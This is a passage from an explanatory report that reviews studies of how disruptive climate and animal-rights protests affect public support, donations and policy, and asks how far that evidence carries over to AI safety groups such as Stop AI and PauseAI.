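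How others describe the groups could also matter. In *Do Words Matter*, Testori (2026) found that media framing and activists' tactics were both associated with how people judged climate activism, and that those judgements were associated with costly support for climate action. The participants in Simpson's experiments read neutral descriptions, and nobody told them that the moderate group was secretly working with the radicals. Simpson and his colleagues think that opponents who convinced people of this could shrink the moderate group's gain in support or even turn it into a loss, while a moderate group that publicly distanced itself from the radicals might gain more. They have not tested either prediction.

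## Does disruption cost the cause itself public support?

Even if a blockade leaves moderate groups slightly better off, it could still turn people against what all the groups want. Whether it does depends on which opinion you measure. In the school crossing example, a researcher could ask the neighbours about four things:

- liking for the protesters: what they think of the parents sitting in the road
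- support for the demand: whether they want the crossing
- concern about the issue: how much they worry about children being run over
- willingness to act: whether they would sign the petition or turn up themselves

A poll showing that people dislike a group doesn't show that its protests backfired. If parents sit down in a road to protest against speeding, a neighbour might come to loathe them and also start to worry about the road, because the protest made her notice how fast the cars usually go.

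Concern also differs from salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about. Someone can worry about the climate as much as she did last year and still stop naming it as one of the country's main problems because her rent went up.

### The activist's dilemma

The activist's dilemma is the finding that tactics that win attention also tend to lower support for those who use them. The name comes from *The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, who tested the loss of support in six experiments. Psyciencia reports a total of 3,399 participants.

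Participants read about activists who behaved either moderately or in a way the researchers call extreme, meaning harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The causes included animal rights, Black Lives Matter, and opposition to abortion and to Donald Trump. In one scenario described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma*, anti-abortion activists blocked the entrance to a clinic. In another, protesters blocked a road and held up cars taking Trump supporters to a campaign event.

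Support for the movement fell in all six experiments, and support for its central cause fell in five. People's politics made little difference. Conservatives became less supportive of the activists at the clinic, and liberals became less supportive of those blocking the road to Trump's event. Willer said the consistency surprised him because he might have expected people to make allowances for their own side.

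Feinberg and colleagues attribute the fall in support to a loss of identification. Observers judge the action immoral, so they feel less emotionally connected to the activists, stop seeing them as people like themselves, and then withdraw their support. The last three experiments measured each of these steps, and the results were consistent with that order. But the researchers randomly assigned only the tactics, so the order of the steps is less certain than the fall itself. Someone might stop supporting a group before deciding that it had behaved immorally.

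Later experiments found drops in support of about one point on a seven-point scale (Simpson's animal rights experiment) and about two points on an eleven-point scale (Berlin).

Every participant in these experiments learns about the moderate protest. Outside a laboratory, most people would never hear about a peaceful march, so a small group's realistic choice is often between a blockade that people dislike and a march that they don't notice. The experiments measure how much support extreme tactics lose among people who are already paying attention, but not whether the extra attention makes up for that loss.

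Activists seem to underestimate how much public support disruption can lose them. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they expected these to increase popular support. Some may not have been seeking popular support. PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020) quotes the researchers' caveat that people who think change is impossible may protest to express themselves, without calculating the effects.

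The researchers allow for exceptions to the dilemma. Willer thinks activists may keep their moral standing if they are resisting a repressive dictatorship, and notes that the civil rights movement won broad support despite being highly disruptive. The Rotman School of Management, where Feinberg works, relays the advice that a little-known movement might start with more extreme action and become moderate later. Extinction Rebellion more or less did this between 2018 and 2023.

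### Does the dilemma apply to climate protest?

Nylund and colleagues' experiments, which compared a paint-spraying blockade with a peaceful rally, partly confirm the dilemma. According to Anthropocene Magazine, participants judged the blockaders more immoral, felt less connected to them and identified with them less. But in the British experiment, people who read about the blockade were more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act on it, than people who read about the rally. Nylund suggests that people may separate activists from their cause more readily in the climate movement than in others, or that support for climate action is now too well established for annoying protesters to weaken it.

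The experiment compared a blockade with a calm rally, so it is hard to tell how much the blockade alarmed people and how much the rally reassured them. The researchers also expected the target to matter, but people reacted in much the same way whether the activists had gone to a fossil fuel company's headquarters or to a shop.

A much larger French experiment, on a representative sample of 8,001 people, found the opposite result for willingness to act. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, compared a control group with people who read about a peaceful march or about activists occupying an office building, blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure. The extreme actions lowered support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and all three fell further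 as the actions became more extreme. The experiment also found no gain for a moderate climate group.

The French study may not have been peer-reviewed yet, but its sample is nearly 16 times the size of the British one, and its control group makes the falls in support easier to interpret. It is the best evidence that disruption can reduce public support for the climate cause as well as for the protesters.

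Clara Vandeweerdt, a political scientist in Copenhagen, found that reading about disruptive climate protests slightly reduced support for the activists' specific demand. *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) describes her comparison of participants who read a real news article with others who read nothing. One article reported a Danish road blockade against new motorways, and another the interruption of a televised snooker match in Britain. Readers were 10 to 19 per cent more likely to name climate change as a major issue, but they were no more worried about it or willing to act, and those who read about the Danish blockade became more supportive of new motorways.

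Vandeweerdt stresses that the gain in salience was much larger than the backlash. The protest was worthwhile if the activists mainly wanted to keep the climate in the news, but not if their main aim was to stop the motorway.

### Extinction Rebellion in 2019

Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, studied responses to Extinction Rebellion's occupation of central London in April 2019. They looked at both an experiment, where everyone read an article, and everyday life, where people picked up bits of news from different places or missed the protest altogether.

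For the first part of the research, a polling company questioned a national panel of 832 people before the occupation, 540 of them during it and 442 afterwards. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9 to 50 per cent. Concern about the environment rose slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations during the occupation and 0.16 by the end. Average support for the disruption and average willingness to join in did not change detectably, but opinions on both spread further apart.

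The occupation may not have caused the rise in concern. Concern rose no more among people who learned about Extinction Rebellion between the surveys than among people who didn't, and school strikes and a David Attenborough documentary were also in the news that spring. Kenward and Brick put more weight on separate polling, in which the share of people who listed the environment among the country's top three issues rose from about 17 to 27 per cent. That rise coincided with heavy news coverage of the occupation, so a link is plausible, but the polling is evidence of the issue's salience more than of concern about it.

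The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,441 other people in the first 31 hours of the occupation, before most of them had seen any coverage. They randomly assigned each person to watch a BBC report, watch a video made by Extinction Rebellion, read a *Daily Mail* article, or watch an unrelated report about Shakespeare's house in London.

Extinction Rebellion's own video increased support for the disruption by about 0.6 standard deviations, which means that a random person who had seen it would be more supportive than a random person who hadn't about two times in three. The BBC report increased support slightly, and the *Mail* article didn't change it. Only the activists' video made people more dissatisfied with the government, and none of the three items changed concern. The video raised willingness to take part by only about 0.1 standard deviations, and the *Mail* article lowered it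 very slightly.

This could explain why opinions in the national panel diverged, since people had heard about the same blocked junctions from different sources. It doesn't show that the *Mail* is worse for protesters than the BBC, because the researchers used only one item from each outlet, and the *Mail* article was fairly neutral and the only item that people had to read. The public was least likely to see the most effective item, because most people learned about the occupation from the ordinary news.

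### Just Stop Oil's first month

Social Change Lab commissioned three YouGov surveys around the protests of April 2022, when Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion blocked oil depots and refineries. About 2,000 people answered each survey, on 29 March, 9 April and 19 April. Nearly all the respondents were different each time, so the results can show changes in average opinion but not in any individual's opinion.

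In the last survey, 56 per cent of respondents opposed Just Stop Oil's protests and 18 per cent supported them. Yet average support for the group's policy goals went from 4.61 to 4.67 out of 7, a change within the margin of error, and concern about climate change stayed the same. The policy questions did not mention the group, so respondents could not simply rate the policies lower because the group annoyed them.

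The share of the public willing to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7 to 11.3 per cent. Social Change Lab converts these 2.6 percentage points into 1.7 million people, a figure that again seems to include children. (The rise of 1.7 percentage points mentioned alongside the M25 study probably comes from confusion with this 1.7 million.) The evidence for the 2.6-point rise is weak, because it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested (p = 0.09).

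If the rise was real, it was in gentler activities than the ones in the news. People said they were more likely to talk to friends about the environment, write to their MP or go on a legal march. They were no more likely to donate, volunteer or break the law.

The lack of a backlash is the firmer result, because the surveys were large enough to rule out all but a tiny fall in average support for the demands. But a major United Nations climate report came out on 4 April and could have hidden a small fall by raising support. The war in Ukraine also took up much of the news, and 38 per cent of people had heard nothing about Just Stop Oil's protests. One commenter on the results thought a backlash might take more than a few days to appear. The researchers agreed that they would have missed a late one, though they expected at least some sign of it during the blockades.

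### A hundred news articles

Critics can fairly say that researchers choose convenient protests to study. Vandeweerdt later led a project that avoids this problem, and its preliminary results appear in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. Her team collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over the two years to October 2025. They drew 100 at random, favoring widely read ones, and had about 26 people read each. They compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who read no article.

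| Measure | Without an article | Change among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Names the environment as a top problem | 13% | Up 13% |
| Supports three environmental policies, on average | 47% | Up 3% |
| Agrees "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54% | Down 5% |
| Concern about climate change | | No measurable change |
| Intention to act | | No measurable change |

The changes are probably in percentage points, which would mean salience doubled from 13 to 26 per cent. A relative rise of 13 per cent would take it only to just under 15 per cent. In groups of this size, that difference could easily be chance, but the team reports the rise as outside the margin of error. In a simple comparison, the difference between 47 and 50 per cent in policy support could also be chance, so that result presumably relies on a finer analysis. The policy result deserves less confidence until the full paper appears.

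The policies were general, such as ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035, and not necessarily what the activists in the article were asking for. That may be why support rose slightly here but fell in the Danish experiment, where participants were asked about the motorways the activists wanted to stop.

Readers identified less as environmentalists, which resembles the loss of identification that Feinberg and colleagues found. Vandeweerdt's team suspects that many readers meant "I'm not like these environmentalists" and still cared about the environment as much as before. The team leans towards thinking the activism helped overall, because policy support matters more directly than identity. Of twelve colleagues they asked, six leaned the same way, one thought the loss of identity mattered more, and five thought it was too close to call.

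Nobody knows how the effects of single articles add up. A reader who sees fifty such stories might change her mind a good deal, or might soon forget each one. The team notes that British environmental attitudes moved away from the activists' views over the same two years, so any gain from protest was too small to reverse the trend.

### Was Just Stop Oil counterproductive?

In a February 2026 paper, Berglund and colleagues split this question into four: whether Just Stop Oil turned the public against net-zero policies, turned the public against climate activism, damaged the policies themselves, or increased the repression of protest.

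Researchers found no sign that Just Stop Oil's campaign turned the public against net zero. Worry about climate change stayed high throughout the campaign, and in a 2023 survey 82 per cent of people called it an important issue, as did 74 per cent of 2019 Conservative voters. Only 16 per cent had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil.

Support for Just Stop Oil's demand, a ban on new oil and gas licences, dipped during the group's busiest summer. In May 2023 more people supported the ban than opposed it, but by July more opposed it. By February 2025 supporters were ahead again.

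Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments are a likelier cause of the shift than a backlash, although the timing would fit one. The shift came mostly from Conservative voters, and ministers were telling them that new licences would make Britain less dependent on Russian energy. In a small online survey, 83 per cent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people out of 250 could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy.

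Even if Just Stop Oil's protests alone changed few minds, the group's unpopularity may have helped the government make its case. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour, which favoured the ban, the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Voters who disliked the group could then dislike the policy without understanding the demand.

Press coverage shows why so few people knew Just Stop Oil's demand. Only about 14 per cent of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. In April 2022, 19 of 27 *Guardian* articles about the group stated its demand clearly, but in June 2023 only two of 34 did. The *Daily Mail* used the term "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles about the group. The paper evidently did not object to law-breaking as such, since it wrote far more warmly about vigilantes who sawed down the cameras that enforce London's charge on polluting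 vehicles.

Some attention did reach the issue. After a surge of coverage of Just Stop Oil, the number of articles about oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, though the government's own decisions on licences could account for much of the increase. The protests at sporting events also brought climate change into sports coverage. In July 2023, 427 sports articles mentioned it, compared with a monthly average of 157.

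Berglund and colleagues point out that the Labour government kept its net-zero programme and the ban on new licences. They were writing before September 2026, when Andy Burnham raised the possibility of more drilling. If he goes ahead, it will be hard to say whether the campaign failed to win its demand or had stopped defending it.

They are less sure about the effects on the climate movement as a whole and on repression. Conservative ministers cited Just Stop Oil when they introduced anti-protest laws, which the police used mainly against the group. But 63 per cent of the public supported criminalising tactics such as roadblocks before most people had heard of Just Stop Oil. A year into the campaign, only 29 per cent thought prison was the right punishment for disruptive but nonviolent protest. In a 2024 poll about jailed Just Stop Oil activists, however, a majority approved of the sentences.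 People were apparently more lenient towards protesters in general than towards this group.

### The four outcomes compared

| Outcome | Fell | No clear change | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for the protesters or their protest | Feinberg and colleagues; Nylund and colleagues; French preprint | Kenward and Brick, panel | Kenward and Brick, after the BBC or activist video |
| Support for the demand or related policies | Feinberg and colleagues, in five of six experiments; French preprint; Danish blockade | Social Change Lab | Hundred news articles |
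| Concern about the issue | | Social Change Lab; hundred news articles; Danish blockade | Nylund and colleagues; Kenward and Brick, panel |
| Willingness to act | French preprint | Hundred news articles; Danish blockade | Nylund and colleagues; Social Change Lab, possibly |

Disruption usually makes protesters less popular, but none of these studies found that it made people less concerned about the climate. The studies disagree about whether it reduces support for the protesters' demands. Most of the drops in support come from experiments that questioned people minutes after they read about a protest, while surveys around real campaigns found little lasting change. Perhaps most people pay too little attention to real protests for their opinions to shift, or perhaps their opinions shift and then recover.

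### How long does a backlash last?

The best evidence on whether public support recovers after disruption comes from a protest at the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race. On 15 April 2023, activists from the British group Animal Rising ran onto the course and delayed the start. More than 400 media articles mentioned the group in one day, and its spokespeople gave over 60 interviews.

Rogers, Ozden and colleagues at Social Change Lab surveyed the same people before and after the protest and compared how each person's answers changed, much as they had for the M25 blockade. The more people had heard about the protest, the more they had thought about animal welfare and the less they agreed that society has a "broken relationship" with animals. The negative effect appeared only among people who were already fairly unsympathetic. People with very favourable views became even more favourable,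 but there were far fewer of them.

Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* reports a follow-up with 1,356 people six months later, in which those who knew about the protest no longer held noticeably worse views about the treatment of animals. But people had also gone back to thinking about animal welfare only as often as they had before the protest.

The recovery appeared on more than one survey question, but the evidence comes from a single protest, which the team later described in a journal article, *Short and Long-Term Effects of Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* (Ostarek, Klein and colleagues, 2025). Public opinion might never have time to recover if a group disrupts something every week. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* says only that the negative effects "may fade", and calls the evidence comparing radical with moderate nonviolent protest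 inconclusive.

### Money and members

A group can lose public support and still gain the volunteers and money it needs to continue. Sign-ups to take action with Animal Rising rose sharply around the Grand National, and donations reached nearly their highest level of the year. Some of those recruits may have stayed with the group for longer than the attention and the backlash lasted.

Faunalytics' *Do Protests Need To Make Sense To Make Money?* looked at donations to Animal Rising and Just Stop Oil over two or three years. The groups received an average of 58 more donations in weeks when they protested, and 20 more for each additional protest in the same week. The researchers also had GPT-4 rate each protest for disruptiveness and for action logic, which is how directly a protest's target and form relate to what it opposes. Blocking an oil depot to protest against oil has high action logic,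 while throwing soup at a painting has almost none.

Disruptive protests with low action logic, meaning that the target had little obvious connection to the cause, won the most coverage and brought in more donations. Throwing soup at a famous painting makes a stranger story than blocking a depot, so more editors run it and more sympathisers see it. The groups may also have pushed harder for donations in the weeks when they were protesting, which would make the protests' effect look larger than it was.

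Among the wider public, however, two British experiments found that disruptive actions with low action logic reduced support for the group, according to *Do disruptive protests work?*, an announcement of a webinar on this research. The protests that most please a group's donors may therefore be the ones that most annoy everyone else. A group that depends on small donations could drift towards such stunts without anyone deciding that they help the cause.

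The same announcement mentions polling from Britain, Sweden and Germany in which disruptive climate protests shifted voting intentions towards pro-climate parties. The Berlin experiment, which tested only one news report, found no such shift.

### Who does the research?

Many of these researchers have ties to the groups they study. Extinction Rebellion used an anonymous donation to fund the study of its 2019 occupation, in which Kenward took part. He also helped Social Change Lab design its 2022 surveys. Davis and Finnerty, who wrote the Just Stop Oil paper with a third author, have belonged to other climate groups that use civil disobedience. For the Grand National study, Animal Rising supplied internal data and told the researchers which attitudes it wanted to influence. The donation study used the groups' own figures.

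These ties don't make the results wrong. Outsiders would struggle to get a group's donation records or to learn the date of a protest early enough to run a survey beforehand. Kenward brought in Brick as an independent adviser, and they published their data and disclosed the funding. The Grand National team reported a backlash, which was probably unwelcome to its partner.

The bigger risk is in how researchers interpret borderline results. Social Change Lab acknowledged that the rise it found in willingness to act could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but still converted it into an estimate of 1.7 million people, a figure that is much easier to remember than the p-value. Kenward and Brick registered their methods after collecting the data but before analysing it, which is a weaker safeguard than registering them before collection. They did not register their analysis of polarisation.

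Researchers who sympathize with protesters can still get results unfavorable to them. Feinberg told the Rotman School that he and his colleagues are "big fans of social movements", but their experiments are still the evidence that critics of disruption cite most readily.

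## Does the climate evidence carry over to AI?

Nobody appears to have published a study of how AI protests affect public opinion, donations, lab employees or government policy. Predictions about the effects of Stop AI's blockades therefore rest on research into protests for other causes, mostly climate. That research is a good guide only if the conditions behind its results also hold for AI, and several of them don't.

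### The nearest studies

*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's appeal on Manifund for money to research AI campaigning, said there was "virtually no empirical research" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. The lab was seeking funding and also hoped to advise AI campaign groups, so it had an interest in saying this, but nothing published since seems to have filled the gap.

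The lab then tested messages, which are easier to test than protests. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a March 2026 trial in which the lab measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on various harms from AI after reading about them. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. Transformer reports that the lab also found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which draws on surveys in five countries, recommends campaigning on everyday concerns.

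These results are a problem for Stop AI, whose main message is extinction, but they may reflect the order of an argument more than its content. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found a case for safety rules that worked with men and women of both ideologies. The case began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then raised the possibility that AI could threaten humanity by itself.

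*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports another survey, taken before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 89 people who answered both times ended with a median estimate of 70 per cent for the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment. People who attend such an event are hardly typical of the public, and they hear far more of the argument in a talk than they would from a protest in which activists chain a door shut.

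*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying protest itself. It examines 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems or the institutions behind them, including the British students who forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that graded their A-levels. The outcomes depended partly on how tangible the harm was, whether the challengers could say who had caused it, and whether the institution had an alternative. Stop AI has a harder case to make than the students, who could point to wrong grades and an obvious culprit, because the extinction it warns of hasn't happened. The paper covers only well-documented, high-impact cases, so it probably leaves out many challenges that failed quietly.

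PauseAI's sign-up figures are the best hint of what brings people into the movement. Sign-ups surged in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning, but PauseAI was also holding protests in Paris, London and Berlin at the time, as Formosa Deportiva notes. The warning seems the more likely cause because it got so much press, but the figures can't separate its effect from that of the protests.

### What do people think of AI in 2026?

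Americans have become more negative about AI over the past year. Gallup (2026) found that 39 per cent think it does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent in 2025 but close to the 40 per cent recorded in 2023. Only 9 per cent think it does more good than harm. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 per cent expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent the previous April. In a Pew survey reported by The Washington Stand, between 61 and 65 per cent of people in each age group said AI was advancing too quickly.

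Regulation is popular too. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that majorities in both parties, and of both users and non-users of AI, want more of it. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, lists an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which almost three-quarters of Americans wanted the government to prevent job losses from AI. But someone who wants help for laid-off workers may not want to halt the training of new models, so these polls are only loosely related to PauseAI's demands.

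No published poll seems to ask whether people have heard of PauseAI or Stop AI. One could be modelled on a Caltech survey that asked registered voters which technology companies they had heard of and included an invented one, Moros. Only 1.8 per cent claimed to know Moros, but far more people claimed to know the invented names in the M25 survey. A poll about AI groups would also need to include invented names, because "Stop AI" sounds like a slogan and many people might wrongly think they had heard of it.

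### Can people tell the groups apart?

Half the British public already supported Friends of the Earth when Just Stop Oil climbed the M25 gantries. No moderate group campaigning on AI is remotely as well known. Navigator Research found that most Americans had heard little or nothing about the building of new data centres, even though it has provoked far more local protest than superintelligence has. Probably even fewer Americans have heard of PauseAI. Because moderate AI groups are so little known, their expected gain from disruptive protest is closer to zero.

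The public doesn't know the radical group, Stop AI, either. Nearly everyone said they had heard of Just Stop Oil by the time of the M25 protest, so a better comparison is Extinction Rebellion in early 2019, when it was little known. Extinction Rebellion had to occupy central London to make half the public aware of it. Four people sitting outside Anthropic for a couple of hours will have little effect on national opinion in either direction. If Stop AI did become famous, many people would be forming their first impression of the movement, and the effect could be larger than any found in the later Just Stop Oil studies.

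Whether PauseAI counts as the moderate group depends on the audience. It uses moderate tactics but makes a drastic demand, unlike the moderate group in Simpson's experiments. Most people already think AI is moving too fast, though, so they may not find the demand drastic. To them, PauseAI is the moderate group beside Stop AI, and it could benefit from the contrast. The benefit would probably be small even if they knew both groups, because Stop AI combines radical tactics with radical demands, and radical demands tended to shrink the benefit in the experiments.

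In governments and AI labs, where the usual proposals are testing and audits, PauseAI is itself the radical flank. Officials who hear its case for a global treaty might then find mandatory audits more reasonable. But Simpson's experiments give little support for this, because radical demands alone didn't significantly help the moderate group.

### An illustration

The M25 study allows a rough estimate of how much a moderate AI group might gain from a blockade. The calculation below uses an invented rise in awareness and treats the association found in the study as causal, which may overstate the gain.

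Suppose a Stop AI blockade makes the national news, and average awareness of the group rises by 0.5 points on the scale the M25 survey used. That is more than twice the rise Just Stop Oil achieved. Each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil went with an extra 0.09 points of support for Friends of the Earth, so the same relationship would give a moderate AI group

0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 points.

In the M25 survey, average support for Friends of the Earth rose by about 0.06 points while the share of supporters rose by 2.6 percentage points. At that rate, 0.045 points is about 20 extra supporters per 1,000 people. But people can't contrast Stop AI with a group they have never heard of. If only those who know the moderate group respond, the gain shrinks in proportion:

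| Who knows the moderate group | Rise in average support | Extra supporters per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.045 | 20 |
| Half the public | 0.0225 | 10 |
| One person in ten | 0.0045 | 2 |
| One person in fifty | 0.0009 | Fewer than 1 |

An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 30 per 1,000, so it could miss even the top row.

The real result could be better or worse than the one in the table. People who notice a Stop AI blockade are probably more likely than average to have heard of PauseAI, which would reduce the loss. News stories might also introduce both groups at once, as some did after the lockdown at OpenAI, though few moderate groups would want to be introduced through a story about alleged threats. But people who don't know PauseAI may not stay neutral, and might decide that everyone who worries about AI is a crank.

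### Who does the protest annoy?

AI companies make a better protest target than motorists. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* cites an NBC survey in which 26 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of AI and 46 per cent a negative one. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes Instagram and Reddit users joking approvingly about the attack on Sam Altman's home while people in the AI world condemned it. Such comments are weaker evidence than a poll, but they suggest that some people would not mind protesters blocking a door at OpenAI.

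Oil companies are unpopular too, but the best-known climate protests mostly disrupted other people, such as drivers, museum visitors or snooker fans. Stop AI's blockades are more like the oil depot protests of April 2022, after which Social Change Lab found no backlash against the demands. This is a reason to expect less public anger, though perhaps only slightly less, since the choice of target made little difference in Nylund's experiments.

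People also enjoy using AI. Social Change Lab argued in *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, June 2025) that they were more infatuated with it than afraid of it. This hardly matters for blockades at the moment, because blocking a door doesn't interrupt anyone's chatbot. It would matter if activists obstructed a data centre that ran the service.

Few people notice protests that don't disrupt commuters. An AI group that wanted as much coverage as Just Stop Oil would be tempted by stunts with little connection to AI, and the climate evidence on backlash would then apply to it much more directly.

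### Experts and parties

A driver angry with Just Stop Oil who asks a climate scientist whether fossil fuels are warming the planet will almost certainly be told that they are, whereas AI researchers give widely varying answers about the risk of extinction. They also disagree about the present. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in late 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. According to Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, some people in AI safety said the finding made them feel physically ill, while researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind doubted that the evidence was rigorous, partly because Anthropic had redacted so much of it.

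When experts disagree, the public has more reason to judge a claim by the people making it. An unpopular protest could therefore reduce belief in AI risk more than a similar climate protest reduces belief in climate change, and an impressive one could increase it more. If so, climate studies would understate both effects for AI. The potential harm seems larger to me than the potential benefit for a group whose claim already sounds like science fiction, but no experiment has tested this.

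American voters split sharply by party over the climate, but so far they are less divided over AI. In a 2024 poll listed by Public Citizen, 77 per cent of all voters and 75 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. Politicians who have raised concerns about AI range from Bernie Sanders on the left to Ron DeSantis and Josh Hawley on the right. An AI blockade is therefore less likely than a climate blockade to alienate one party's voters because of who supports it.

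The lack of a party is also a disadvantage, because Just Stop Oil had Labour to turn its demand into policy, whereas no major party has adopted a pause. The neutrality may not last. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to ban new data centres until Congress passes AI legislation. Transformer reports that a network of political funds backed by technology investors launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support pro-AI candidates. If opposition to AI becomes a left-wing cause, the climate evidence will apply to it more closely, which would be bad for the activists.

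### The people inside the labs

Climate researchers have surveyed the public, which made sense because few activists expected to win over oil company staff. Frontier AI labs, by contrast, employ many people who already fear what they are building. Employees can also change what a company does. In 2018, after thousands of Google workers objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, Google announced it would not renew the contract.

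AI protesters have an audience that climate protesters mostly lacked, and nobody has measured how it reacts. A worried engineer who walks past a hunger striker every morning might resign, speak up at a meeting or decide that the safety movement is irrational. Public opinion data can't show which of these reactions is most common. Nor can it show how officials react, since they may care less about a protest's popularity than about whether meeting PauseAI will look like rewarding Stop AI. The climate evidence is least informative about these reactions, and much of the argument within AI safety is about them.

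### The dispute within AI safety

Leicht warns in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the field "is summoning spirits it cannot control". He expects a popular movement to adopt cruder slogans and worse policies than the researchers who started it. Transformer also quotes his complaint that such a movement would associate reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters", which is the negative radical flank effect. Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved into AI safety in 2021, has a similar worry. He told Transformer that the two sides can't even agree on how much water data centres use.

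Another objection is that it is too early to imitate climate tactics. Social Change Lab lists five things a movement needs: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. In June 2025 it thought that grievances about AI were scattered, that no trigger event had occurred and that no such leader had emerged. On this view, Stop AI has copied the climate movement's recent tactics without the decades of environmental organising that preceded Extinction Rebellion. The lab itself drew the opposite conclusion and urged the movement to hurry. The objection has also weakened since then, because the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation look a lot like trigger events.

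The blogger Scott Alexander has made a more careful argument about access to the labs, concerning campaigns that tell companies to stop unilaterally and employees to quit. Guido Reichstadter's demand of Anthropic was close to this. According to thezvi's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports working for a global pause but thinks it will probably fail. If it does, he argues, much of humanity's chance depends on having people inside the companies who take safety seriously, and a campaign that drives them out reduces that chance.

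Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a pause has a 20 per cent chance of being agreed, and humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with a pause and a 50 per cent chance without one. The overall chance of survival is 58 per cent. Now suppose a campaign raises the chance of a pause to 25 per cent but drives cautious staff out of the labs, so that the chance of survival without a pause falls to 40 per cent. The overall chance drops to 52.5 per cent. If the chance of survival without a pause fell only to 48 per cent, the overall chance would rise slightly, to 58.5 per cent. The disagreement is largely about how much a campaign would reduce the chance of survival without a pause.

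thezvi thinks Alexander has this wrong. Anyone who is helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue, and people who leave a lab while raising the alarm get results. Coxon is the obvious example, since few employees who stayed have had as much public influence as he did by leaving. But one famous resignation doesn't show what fifty would do, because later ones would be less newsworthy and the companies would have lost fifty cautious people. Michaël Trazzi's conditional demand avoids most of this dispute. A company that promises to stop if its rivals do can keep its safety staff in the meantime.

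Ball thinks the climate movement went wrong when it drifted from opposing carbon emissions into hostility towards growth and energy use in general. He worries that AI safety is making the same mistake over recursive self-improvement, drifting from a reasonable fear of AI that designs its successors without human control to hostility towards any use of AI in AI research. He argues that people have long used technologies to improve those same technologies, and that banning this for AI would also hold back medicine and safety research. He supports audits, public reports of dangerous incidents, and outside evaluators working inside the labs.

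The comparison is unfair to much of the climate movement, since Social Change Lab says climate activists want clean, cheap energy, not less energy. It fits Stop AI better, because that group's demands go well beyond preventing extinction. Ball's employer would lose a great deal from a pause, but he says he is speaking only for himself, and whether his argument is sound doesn't depend on his employer's interests.

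Defenders of protest reply that insiders have already had a chance to influence policy. Transformer lists their achievements, including President Biden's executive order on AI and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Donald Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of the Act. In its report on the movement, Social Change Lab called most AI advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* describes the usual sequence, in which researchers raise the alarm, powerful interests ignore them, campaigners march, and some of them turn to direct action when marching fails.

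Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab offers Insulate Britain as a precedent. Its roadblocks were very unpopular, but she credits them with drawing so much attention to home insulation that moderate groups won policy changes. This is only partly encouraging for Stop AI, because those moderate groups already existed, had practical proposals ready, and were asking the government to pay for something most people would like.

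Other defenders argue that people who believe AI may kill everyone within a few years should act accordingly. In December 2026 Pho described a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and "their openness to drastic measures". Both the urgency and the restraint were evident at a picnic that October between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), most people there were discussing policy, but one had turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay, and another was reconsidering a PhD. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI, said he now crosses the road in front of moving cars because saving ten seconds is worth the tiny risk. He began a hunger strike a month later.

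The gap between belief and action is a fair criticism of someone who talks about the end of the world and does nothing. But it is a poor argument for any particular tactic, because urgency makes mistakes more harmful as well as making action more important. If AI really is three years from disaster, a movement that spends a year recovering from a backlash loses a third of the time it has left. Giving up a salary to do safety research is also a drastic measure, though a less visible one. The consistency argument does explain why calm behaviour can make a warning harder to believe.

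### A closer precedent: genetically modified crops

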